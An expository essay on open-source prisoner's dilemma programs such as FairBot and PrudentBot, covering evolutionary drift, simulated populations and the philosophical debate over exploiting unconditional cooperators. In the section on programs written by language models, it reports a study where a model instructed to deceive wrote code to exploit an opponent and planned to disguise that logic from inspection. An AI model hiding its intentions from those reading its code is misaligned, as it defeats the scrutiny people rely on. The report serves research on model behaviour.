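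In a population of 60% CooperateBots and 40% FairBots, a lone DefectBot earns 2.2 and a lone PrudentBot earns 2.6. PrudentBot earns at least as much as each of the other three programs whatever the shares are, so its share never falls. If there are any PrudentBots at the start, both DefectBots and CooperateBots die out. Among these four programs, exploiting unconditional cooperators protects cooperation because it removes the programs that DefectBots can exploit.

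The third step of the objection is wrong even without PrudentBots. DefectBots reduce the number of CooperateBots, and once FairBots outnumber the CooperateBots that are left, FairBots earn more than DefectBots and recover. If the FairBots have died out by chance, a new one earns 1 point against each DefectBot, the same as DefectBots earn against each other, and two FairBots earn 2 each when they meet. The reader had called an equilibrium stable only if a player who deviates slightly does strictly worse. A population of DefectBots is not stable in this sense, and neither is a population of any other program that defects against its own copy, because such a program earns 1 against itself and FairBot never earns less than 1 against anything.

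The complaint that PrudentBots cooperate with other exploitable programs is better founded. One such program is JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that JustBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. In a population of PrudentBots and JustBots everyone earns 2, so the JustBots' share, j, can drift to any value. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else then exploits the JustBots and earns 1 + 2j. This is more than 2 when j exceeds one half, so the program can invade through JustBots even though PrudentBots prevent invasion through CooperateBots.

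### The same drift in the repeated game

Evolutionary game theorists have studied this problem for decades in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat plays FairBot's role. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak modelled a finite population with three strategies. The population cycled from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperating, and back to always defecting.

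García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show how drift can open a cooperative population to defectors. In their simulations of 20 players, the population much of the time contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, who all cooperate and earn the same. When the number of unconditional cooperators happens to grow large enough, defectors invade.

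García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless mutant makes it possible for another to invade that couldn't have done so alone. They report that, given enough repetitions, every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way, however sophisticated the strategies are. They conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on how players come up with new strategies than on how clever the strategies are.

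Their general result doesn't carry over to programs that read each other's code. In the repeated game, a player sees only what the opponent does, so a mutant can differ in ways that never show in play. A copy-matching program immediately defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so it can't be invaded indirectly. FairBot and PrudentBot ignore differences in the text that don't affect what they test, which lets neutral mutants in. The point about new strategies still applies, however. PrudentBot can stop a drift towards CooperateBots only if mutation, or a programmer, supplies a PrudentBot before the DefectBots have taken over. DefectBot may well appear first, because it is a far shorter program.

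FairBot also has an advantage over tit-for-tat after a collapse, because it loses nothing to defectors. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, so it loses a little to every defector it meets. A few tit-for-tat players among many defectors therefore do worse than the defectors, unless the tit-for-tat players meet each other often enough.

This advantage disappears if more complicated programs cost more to run. García and Traulsen note that Imhof and colleagues charged tit-for-tat a small cost for its complexity. Suppose that FairBot pays 0.1 points per match and PrudentBot, which runs two tests, pays 0.2. Four things change:

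- CooperateBots no longer need luck to replace FairBots, since they save the 0.1 points.
- PrudentBot earns more than FairBot only while CooperateBots make up more than 10% of the population.
- DefectBot overtakes PrudentBot as an exploiter if more than 80% of the population are CooperateBots.
- FairBots can't re-enter a population of DefectBots until they make up more than 10% of it.

FairBots, CooperateBots and PrudentBots all earn 1.9 when FairBots make up 85% of the population, CooperateBots 10% and PrudentBots 5%. A population that strays from this balance moves around it in ever wider swings. CooperateBots replace FairBots, PrudentBots replace CooperateBots, and FairBots replace PrudentBots because less is deducted from their payoffs. As the swings widen, DefectBots become more likely to arrive when nearly all the programs are CooperateBots.

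In the repeated game, the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" can also exploit unconditional cooperators. It repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. If players never make mistakes, it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator forever, but if it defects once by accident, it earns T and keeps defecting.

| Round | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a copy |
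|---|---|---|
| 1 | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| 2, with a mistake by the first player | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| 3 | (D,C) | (D,D) |
| 4 | (D,C) | (C,C) |

A player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns T and so keeps defecting, whereas two copies of the strategy return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. Occasional mistakes therefore serve the same purpose as PrudentBot's DefectBot test, and unconditional cooperators can no longer drift in freely. García and van Veelen note that the strategy does better than tit-for-tat when players make mistakes but that unconditional defectors can still invade it. Against a defector, it cooperates every second round and gets the sucker's payoff, which PrudentBot never gets.

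### Simulated populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics on eight programs that read each other's code: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TatBot 1, DBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot and CUPOD. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and drew 1,000 starting populations at random. All of them ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this game.

| Programs left at the end | Runs |
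|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TatBot 1 | 955 |
| DupocBot and TatBot 1 | 30 |
| DupocBot | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

CooperateBot survived in 962 of the 1,000 runs. DupocBot, the FairBot with a proof budget, survived in all of them, always with a share of at least 15%. The programs that exploit CooperateBot died out because they did badly against the other programs. Once they were gone, the survivors each earned 2 and their shares stopped changing.

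CooperateBots can make up at most two thirds of such a population. With these payoffs, a DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from the other two survivors, so it gains once CooperateBots exceed that share. OBot sets a second limit, because it exploits TatBot 1 and cooperates with CooperateBot. It earns 2c + 3t, where c is the share of CooperateBots and t the share of TatBots, and this must not exceed 2. When CooperateBots are at their maximum of 2/3, TatBots can therefore make up at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. This agrees with the equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues list, where DupocBot's share is never below 1/9.

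These results show that cooperation can establish itself in a mixed population without any program exploiting CooperateBots in the end. They don't test the drift objection, because replicator dynamics has no mutation or chance events. Unlike in a real population, a program that has died out can never return, and nothing can push a population with 60% CooperateBots over the limit.

The choice of programs also matters. García and Traulsen similarly criticize the three-strategy model of the repeated game because two of its strategies are cooperative, which favours cooperation from the start. When they included every strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. Duclaux and colleagues checked their own choice with three other sets of programs.

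| Programs in the set | Runs that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 7 (without CUPOD) | 100% |
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 (with DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot) | 97.5% |
| 12 (also with CIMCIC and DIMDID) | 100% |

In the set of ten, DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DupocBot, which raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers those of the program that resists them. CIMCIC makes up for this in the set of twelve, because it acts much like DupocBot but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognize it. The original eight programs also did slightly worse when Duclaux and colleagues assumed that proofs of failed searches fit within the budget, with 95.9% of runs reaching full cooperation.

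PrudentBot is in none of the four sets, but its results against the three survivors are known, so one can calculate its effect on them. If the proofs it needs are too long for its budget, it defects against all three and earns 3c. This exceeds 2 only when CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population, so PrudentBot can't enter and does no better than DefectBot.

If the proofs fit, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself. It then earns 2 + c − 2t, so by the break-even rule it spreads if there are more than two CooperateBots for every TatBot. One example starts with a population of 2/3 CooperateBots, 2/9 TatBots and 1/9 DupocBots, and replaces 1% of each group with PrudentBots.

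1. At first PrudentBot earns about 2.2 and spreads.
2. CooperateBot now earns 2 − 3p and TatBot 1 earns 2 − 2p, while DupocBot still earns 2. CooperateBots and TatBots both decline, and the CooperateBots decline faster.
3. Once there are fewer than two CooperateBots per TatBot, PrudentBot earns less than DupocBot and loses ground to it.
4. In the end only DupocBots and PrudentBots remain, in the same ratio to each other as at the start. About 92% of the population are DupocBots and 8% are PrudentBots.

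PrudentBot gains no lasting advantage over DupocBot, but it eliminates the CooperateBots. The TatBots die out too, because they punish PrudentBot, though they never exploited anyone in that population. A DefectBot would have earned 2 in the old population, enough to break even, but it earns 0 in the new one.

### Strategies written in prose

A conflict between these two kinds of program decides the outcome in a study of strategies written in plain English. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), a language model reads pairs of strategies and decides what each would do to the other. One player either splits a sum of 60 equally or takes all of it, and then the players swap roles. Because each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, the two rounds together form a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7.55, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43.

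Four of the nine strategies resemble programs in the open-source game. Generous always shares, like CooperateBot. Mirror shares with those who would share with it, like FairBot. Chivalry treats others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator, like TatBot 1. Cooperation coalition most resembles PrudentBot, since it shares with cooperators but takes from those that are "overly generous".

Mirror came first in the tournament with 59.06 points, the coalition second with 59.01, and Chivalry third with 57.65. Generous came eighth with 48.08, ahead only of Selfish, which always takes. Glass then modelled a population in which better strategies become more common, and started it from 2,000 random mixtures. Under strong selection, the population settled in one of two states.

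| | 79.6% of starts | 20.4% of starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 33% | 30% |
| Cooperation coalition | 33% | 1% |
| Conditional cooperator | 33% | under 1% |
| Chivalry | under 1% | 19% |
| Generous | under 1% | 17% |
| Two other conditional strategies together | under 1% each | 34% |

Nearly every encounter in both states is cooperative, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%. The coalition has driven out the unconditional cooperators in the first state, while Chivalry protects them in the second by reducing the payoff of programs that exploit them. Glass argues that the coalition "closes the neutral-drift channel", since unconditional cooperators then earn strictly less than conditional ones even when there are no defectors left. PrudentBot has the same effect in the three-program model.

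Protection works only when a lot is at stake. For sums below about 26, the second state disappears because exploiters lose too little when a protector refuses to share. It also disappears if about 11% of the authors choose their strategies to maximize everyone's welfare instead of their own payoff. Glass finds that if these authors all submit Generous, total welfare is lower than with almost any other choice, because the self-interested authors respond with strategies that exploit it.

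The coalition is harsher than PrudentBot, so its success is only indirect evidence about PrudentBot. It also takes from Chivalry and three other strategies, all of which refuse to share with Selfish and would therefore pass a DefectBot test. Part of its lead over Chivalry comes from this extra income.

### Programs written by language models

Language models could also be a source of new programs, alongside people and evolution. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can tell how a program will treat an unconditional cooperator. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced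 all the names in the code with meaningless strings. TatBot 1 needs this information about its opponent, and the models got it by reading the code, without running it or proving anything.

In the second part, the language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two copies of the model each submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the programs played ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each copy then saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one. This happened ten times, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each pairing. They instructed the model either to maximize its score, to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximize it and deceive the opponent where that helped.

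Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those written under the deceptive instruction most often tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program. Those written under the cooperative instruction rarely did this and mostly defended themselves. All three types scored best against cooperative opponents, but exploited them only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average scores, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers took over from every starting mix.

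This doesn't establish whether such programs exploit unconditional cooperators. The cooperative instruction told the model to defend its score if necessary, so the resulting programs were conditional cooperators, and the study reports no match between a model's program and a CooperateBot. The nearest case comes from the coin game, where a model with the deceptive instruction noticed that its opponent's program was fully predictable, ignored the history of play and didn't react to the code it was shown. The model concluded that the opponent was "exploitable" and wrote a program that calculated the opponent's next step before choosing its own. It also planned to disguise this calculation as a simple rule so that the opponent wouldn't notice it when reading the code.

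## The cold virus and the morality of exploiting cooperators

Taking a point from a program that would have cooperated anyway can look like a vice, and Barasz and colleagues themselves ask whether FairBot's cooperation with opponents that blindly trust it might be a virtue. This objection mixes three questions: which program scores more, whether taking the extra point is fair, and whether the points describe what the players actually want. The first is the easiest. PrudentBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot where FairBot gets 2, and whether exploiting CooperateBot raises PrudentBot's total score depends on how many other opponents punish it.

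### A cold as a prisoner's dilemma

Barasz and colleagues answer that it is too tempting to imagine the other player as a person, and their example uses a cold virus instead. Someone with a common cold must decide whether to go out, and would rather stay at home and spare their friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make its host ill enough to need hospital care, which would give it a small chance of causing an outbreak there. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. The virus "cooperates" by staying mild, and the person cooperates by going out and spreading it.

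The example comes without numbers, but the usual payoffs fit it.

| | Virus stays mild (C) | Virus mutates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes out and infects friends (C) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Person stays at home (D) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The person's best outcome is a mild cold and healthy friends (3 points), and the worst is a stay in hospital and sick friends (0). The virus gets 3 points if it can spread through both the friends and the hospital, 2 if it can spread only through the friends, 1 if only through the hospital, and 0 if it can't spread at all.

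Staying at home is better for the person in both columns. The virus stays mild whatever the person does, so it is a CooperateBot. Under FairBot's rule, the person would go out and infect their friends in return for the virus not making them sicker. PrudentBot's rule also depends on what the virus does to someone who is certain to stay at home. It stays mild then too, so the person stays at home and gets a payoff of 3.

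The example doesn't depend on the harm that the "cooperative" move does to bystanders, though that harm may make it look rigged. If going out only meant giving up a comfortable evening in bed, hardly anyone would think the person owed it to the virus to go.

Barasz and colleagues admit that the virus's payoffs are artificial. Making the host sicker has usually given cold viruses fewer chances to spread, so a real one has nothing to gain by "defecting". This doesn't affect the person's decision, which depends only on their own payoffs and on the virus staying mild.

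LaVictoire's remark about making concessions to rocks generalizes the example. Almost anything can be turned into a CooperateBot:

1. Take something that doesn't react to you, such as a rock on a hillside.
2. Take some harm that it isn't doing, such as falling on you, and call this its cooperation.
3. Invent preferences for it. Say that the rock would like to fall, and would like even more to have its moss scraped off.
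4. Scraping off the moss is a small nuisance for you, and a falling rock would be a larger one. You are now in a prisoner's dilemma with a rock that cooperates.

Nothing restricts the third step, so one could decide that the rock wants its moss watered just as easily as that it wants its moss scraped off. A person who owed cooperation to everything that cooperates would then have to do both.

This is a good argument against using FairBot's rule as a general guide to decisions. It is weaker in a contest between programs, where the organizer fixes the payoffs and every entry has an author. When PrudentBot defects against a CooperateBot, its author gains a point and the other author loses two, so the pair's total falls from 4 to 3. The DefectBot test doesn't distinguish the two situations, since neither a rock nor a trusting person's program reacts to a defector.

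### When the player cares about the opponent

LaVictoire's announcement included the caveat that some things can't base their actions on yours but still have interests you care about. If you would prefer (C,C) to (D,C), you are not in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Barasz and colleagues note that someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends would have different payoffs. They add that a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly might be worth negotiating with. They say both possibilities are far more relevant to human beings than to viruses.

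Suppose a player values each of the opponent's points at w times one of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2w to the player, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, because the victim gets nothing. The player therefore prefers mutual cooperation when w is greater than 1/2.

| Weight w | (D,C) | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
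| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma below one half, but above it, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. The last row is the table that Howard (1988) gives in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* for close relatives, whose shared genes benefit from both players' points. He writes that in that case "there is no problem."

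For other payoffs, a player should spare CooperateBot if w exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), the exploiter's gain divided by the victim's loss. With payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0, a weight of one tenth is enough. With 100, 50, 25 and 0, the exploiter gains as much as the victim loses, so the player would have to care about the opponent as much as about themselves.

In that last game, moderate concern (w = ½) makes the outcomes worth 100 for (D,C), 75 for (C,C), 50 for (C,D) and 37.5 for (D,D). Mutual defection is now the worst outcome, which makes this a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. The player still does best by exploiting a cooperator, but now does best by giving in to a defector. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) calls a player who behaves this way a bully.

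Concern for the opponent also changes which program a player should submit. These are the values for a player with w = 1 and the usual payoffs.

| Program submitted | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| FairBot | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

For this player, FairBot does at least as well as PrudentBot against all four opponents. Barasz and colleagues count FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a waste, but this player gains from it. CooperateBot still isn't clearly the best choice for this player, because PrudentBot defects against it.

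Some moral objections have nothing to do with the opponent's welfare. A merchant may be indifferent to his customers and still think it wrong to cheat the ones who trust him. The payoffs can include this objection too. If guilt about cheating a trusting opponent lowers the player's payoff by u points, (D,C) is worth 3 − u, and cooperating is better when u is greater than 1. Any scruple strong enough to change the player's move can be included in the payoffs in the same way.

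LaVictoire's position is therefore very hard to refute, but it is also narrower than it seems. Once the payoff table includes everything the player cares about, the player should take 3 over 2 almost by definition. The remaining disagreement is about which real situations have such a table. A programmer who cares what happens to trusting people but not to rocks needs a separate table for each, and a program that can tell them apart by something other than how they play.

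### The trusting opponent

One can object to the DefectBot test without caring about CooperateBot. CooperateBot will cooperate with PrudentBot, so it seems that how it would treat DefectBot, which isn't in the match, shouldn't matter to PrudentBot. In 2026 a designer of FairBot variants had a similar worry about a step that resembled running the opponent against CooperateBot, and wondered why a player should care whether its opponent exploits someone else.

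This objection fails if the test serves only to predict. PrudentBot uses the match with DefectBot as evidence of how the opponent would respond to a defection by PrudentBot. But the objection does apply if one defends the test as punishment for how opponents treat third parties, and Yudkowsky, one of PrudentBot's authors, offered such a defence. Replying to the 2013 tournament entrant who had promised to reward cooperation with CooperateBot, he wrote, at least half in jest, that it is common sense to defect against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot.

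Another participant reminded Yudkowsky of his own essay, *Tolerate Tolerance*. In it, he accepts that cooperation is unstable unless somebody punishes defection, but warns against also punishing people who merely fail to punish defectors. Doing so, he writes, can preserve an arrangement "even if it's harmful to everyone involved". His example is an artificial intelligence researcher who finds something nice to say about everybody's ideas, including hopeless ones. Yudkowsky resolved not to think less of the researcher for this, because otherwise he could work only with people who shared all his dislikes.

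There is a serious case on the other side. A reader of the essay pointed to a 1986 model by Robert Axelrod, in which cooperation is stable only if players also punish those who don't punish. Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, cites the same work and quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who thought a social contract could secure stable cooperation only if each member promised to cooperate, to join in punishing any defection, and to treat members who don't join in as defectors.

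PrudentBot only partly follows this contract. It defects against DefectBot and against CooperateBot, which doesn't punish DefectBot for defecting. But it cooperates with FairBot, which doesn't punish CooperateBot for that failure. A strict follower of Maynard Smith's contract would have to defect against FairBot as well. PrudentBot therefore does tolerate tolerance, one step further along than the essay asks.

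It's doubtful, though, that PrudentBot's defection is a punishment. Punishers usually give something up to punish, whereas PrudentBot gains. CooperateBot fares the same against PrudentBot as against DefectBot, since each gets 3 points and leaves it with 0. If PrudentBot is punishing CooperateBot for rewarding exploiters, it does so by exploiting CooperateBot itself. Wanting to punish and wanting the best payoff lead to different choices only when exploitation doesn't give the best payoff. Given the payoffs of the player with w = 1, someone who wanted to punish CooperateBot would still defect and accept 3 instead of 4, while someone who wanted the best payoff would cooperate.

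Punishment also doesn't fit the cold virus example. That example is persuasive because exploiting a virus wrongs nobody, but punishment makes sense only when someone is to blame and could have submitted a different program. So the two defences cover different opponents, and when a person wrote the opponent, exploitation has to be justified as punishment alone.

### Constrained and reciprocal cooperators

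Philosophers and economists were already arguing about this in the 1980s. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore remarked that rational behaviour includes exploiting bad play. He was criticizing theorists who assume that their opponents reason as they do. He compared them to a bridge expert who usually loses, calls it bad luck, and explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had also played correctly.

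FairBot fits the comparison only partly. It never gets the sucker's payoff, so it doesn't lose as the expert does, but it does leave a point on the table whenever an opponent plays badly. Binmore's remark concerns what is rational, and the bridge table suggests why fairness doesn't come up: the players have agreed to a contest in which profiting from mistakes is part of the game. Whether CooperateBot's author has agreed to anything similar depends on the setting. An entrant in a tournament has. (Since Binmore rejected all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, his standard would make PrudentBot's cooperation with its own copy bad play too.)

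The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that rationality and morality coincide. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he described a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with those who will cooperate in return but not with those who would take advantage. He assumed that people can see each other's intentions to some extent, much as programs in the open-source prisoner's dilemma can read each other's source code. Constrained maximizers also serve the common good by seeking their own profit.

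Peter Danielson, another Canadian philosopher, pointed out that this doesn't explain why someone seeking their own profit should cooperate with people who would cooperate regardless. He proposed a reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only with those whose cooperation is conditional. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he wrote both characters as Prolog programs that could examine one another, and played them against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the results, given here in the usual points.

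| Program | against an unconditional cooperator | against an unconditional defector | against a constrained maximizer | against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot get the same scores against the corresponding opponents. Danielson found this pattern two decades before PrudentBot, though his programs only approximated the two ideas and couldn't be matched coherently with some opponents.

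Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The constrained maximizer always sells at a fair price, though he doesn't give his goods away. The reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

Philipps also explains why Danielson's rule is more complicated than Gauthier's. A player can cooperate or defect, so there are four possible rules for responding to the opponent's expected move. Gauthier's is to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. There are 16 possible rules for responding to which of those four rules the opponent follows. Danielson's is to cooperate with players who follow Gauthier's rule and defect against players who follow any of the other three. A player who responds only to the opponent's expected move can't do this. His observation informally anticipates the theorem that a modal agent has to consider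 how its opponent plays against a third party to do what PrudentBot does.

Danielson was cautious at first about his conclusions. In his 1988 review of Gauthier's book, he claimed that reciprocal cooperation solves the prisoner's dilemma, but added that nobody had tested this against the "unexpected deviousness" of a tournament and invited readers to take part in one. He also noted that he had preferred a version of the conditional rule for the repeated game.

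The same review describes "selfsame co-operation", a rule for two players called Al and Betty. Al cooperates with anyone who is committed to this rule towards him, and Betty cooperates with anyone who is committed to it towards her. In the Prolog version, a player looks in the opponent's program for the clause that states the rule. This resembles the copy-matching program, except that only one clause has to match, not the whole text.

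The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such results show what a person in a dilemma should do, since someone who has formed a visible intention to cooperate may still gain by dropping it when the time comes. The results are more relevant to someone designing a program, because the program will carry out its rule. Barasz and colleagues see only the slightest analogy between their programs and people who try to read each other's minds. They think governments and corporations are a closer match, but that applying the results even to them would not be straightforward.

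### Rabbits and foxes

According to Philipps, Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson gave the charge a chapter of his book and answered it on moral as well as rational grounds. He argued that constrained maximizers support unconditional cooperators, whom exploiters prey on, and so indirectly support the exploiters they most want to exclude. A society of reciprocal cooperators would push out the unconditional cooperators, and the exploiters would then disappear too.

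Philipps illustrates the argument with a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He takes the example from Gauthier's *Moral Artifice* (1988), a reply to Danielson and two other reviewers.

The factual part of Danielson's argument is sound in simple cases. In the four-program population calculated earlier, DefectBots live off CooperateBots, and PrudentBots drive out both. Philipps objects to the moral conclusion. Stated as a practical rule, it is that we should eliminate the weak to deprive the wicked of their victims. His example, from Germany in the early 1990s, is a proposal to get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack. He says that once real people replace the rabbits, this attempt to derive morality from rationality has obviously failed.

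He finds the same pattern in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, lending at excessive interest. Bentham thought usurers, like pike in a carp pond, did society good by shaking people out of their sluggishness and teaching them to look after themselves. German liberals found this convincing, and the criminal code of 1871 didn't mention usury, but legislators soon added it.

Philipps seems right that a useful effect on the population doesn't make the treatment of the victims fair. The argument also has a gap on its own terms, because exploiting CooperateBots isn't the only way to weaken DefectBots. A program like TatBot 1 refuses to cooperate with any program that exploits a CooperateBot, which lowers the exploiters' scores without harming the CooperateBots. Someone whose real aim was to weaken DefectBots would have to explain why they preferred the method that also earns them an extra point.

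Philipps considers a protective rule of this kind, which defects against Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and cooperates with everybody else. He calls it unreasonable as it stands, since it would also cooperate with plain defectors, but thinks it might survive alongside other rules that kept the defectors in check.

Annette Baier, another of the reviewers, agreed with Gauthier that a morality based on kinship and affection exposes people to exploitation. The people at risk are those whose affection makes them cooperate unconditionally. Gauthier's rule would let them stop cooperating with anyone who abuses their cooperation, but Danielson's would let others exploit those who don't stop.

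Jean Hampton expected Gauthier to say that people who think human beings have value in themselves must explain what reason anyone has to respect that value, and she accepted the challenge. Those who think that trusting opponents deserve cooperation must likewise give a player who wants only points a reason to forgo one. A player who accepted that reason would no longer have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

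Philipps also doubts that exploiting unconditional cooperators is rational. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, he argues, neither can safely cooperate first, because each knows the other is ready to exploit. He would have players who follow the same rule cooperate by default, and says Danielson had already proposed a narrower version of this. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy without any such default.

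His remaining argument is that haggling wastes time. He cites the sociologist Max Weber on American department stores, which helped modern capitalism grow by offering everyone the same low price without bargaining. Fixed prices were first introduced for religious and moral reasons. The argument about wasted time applies to PrudentBot more directly than the worry about distrust does. A runnable PrudentBot has to finish a very long search before it can exploit a CooperateBot, whereas FairBot, like the merchant with fixed prices, gives up the extra point and saves the time.
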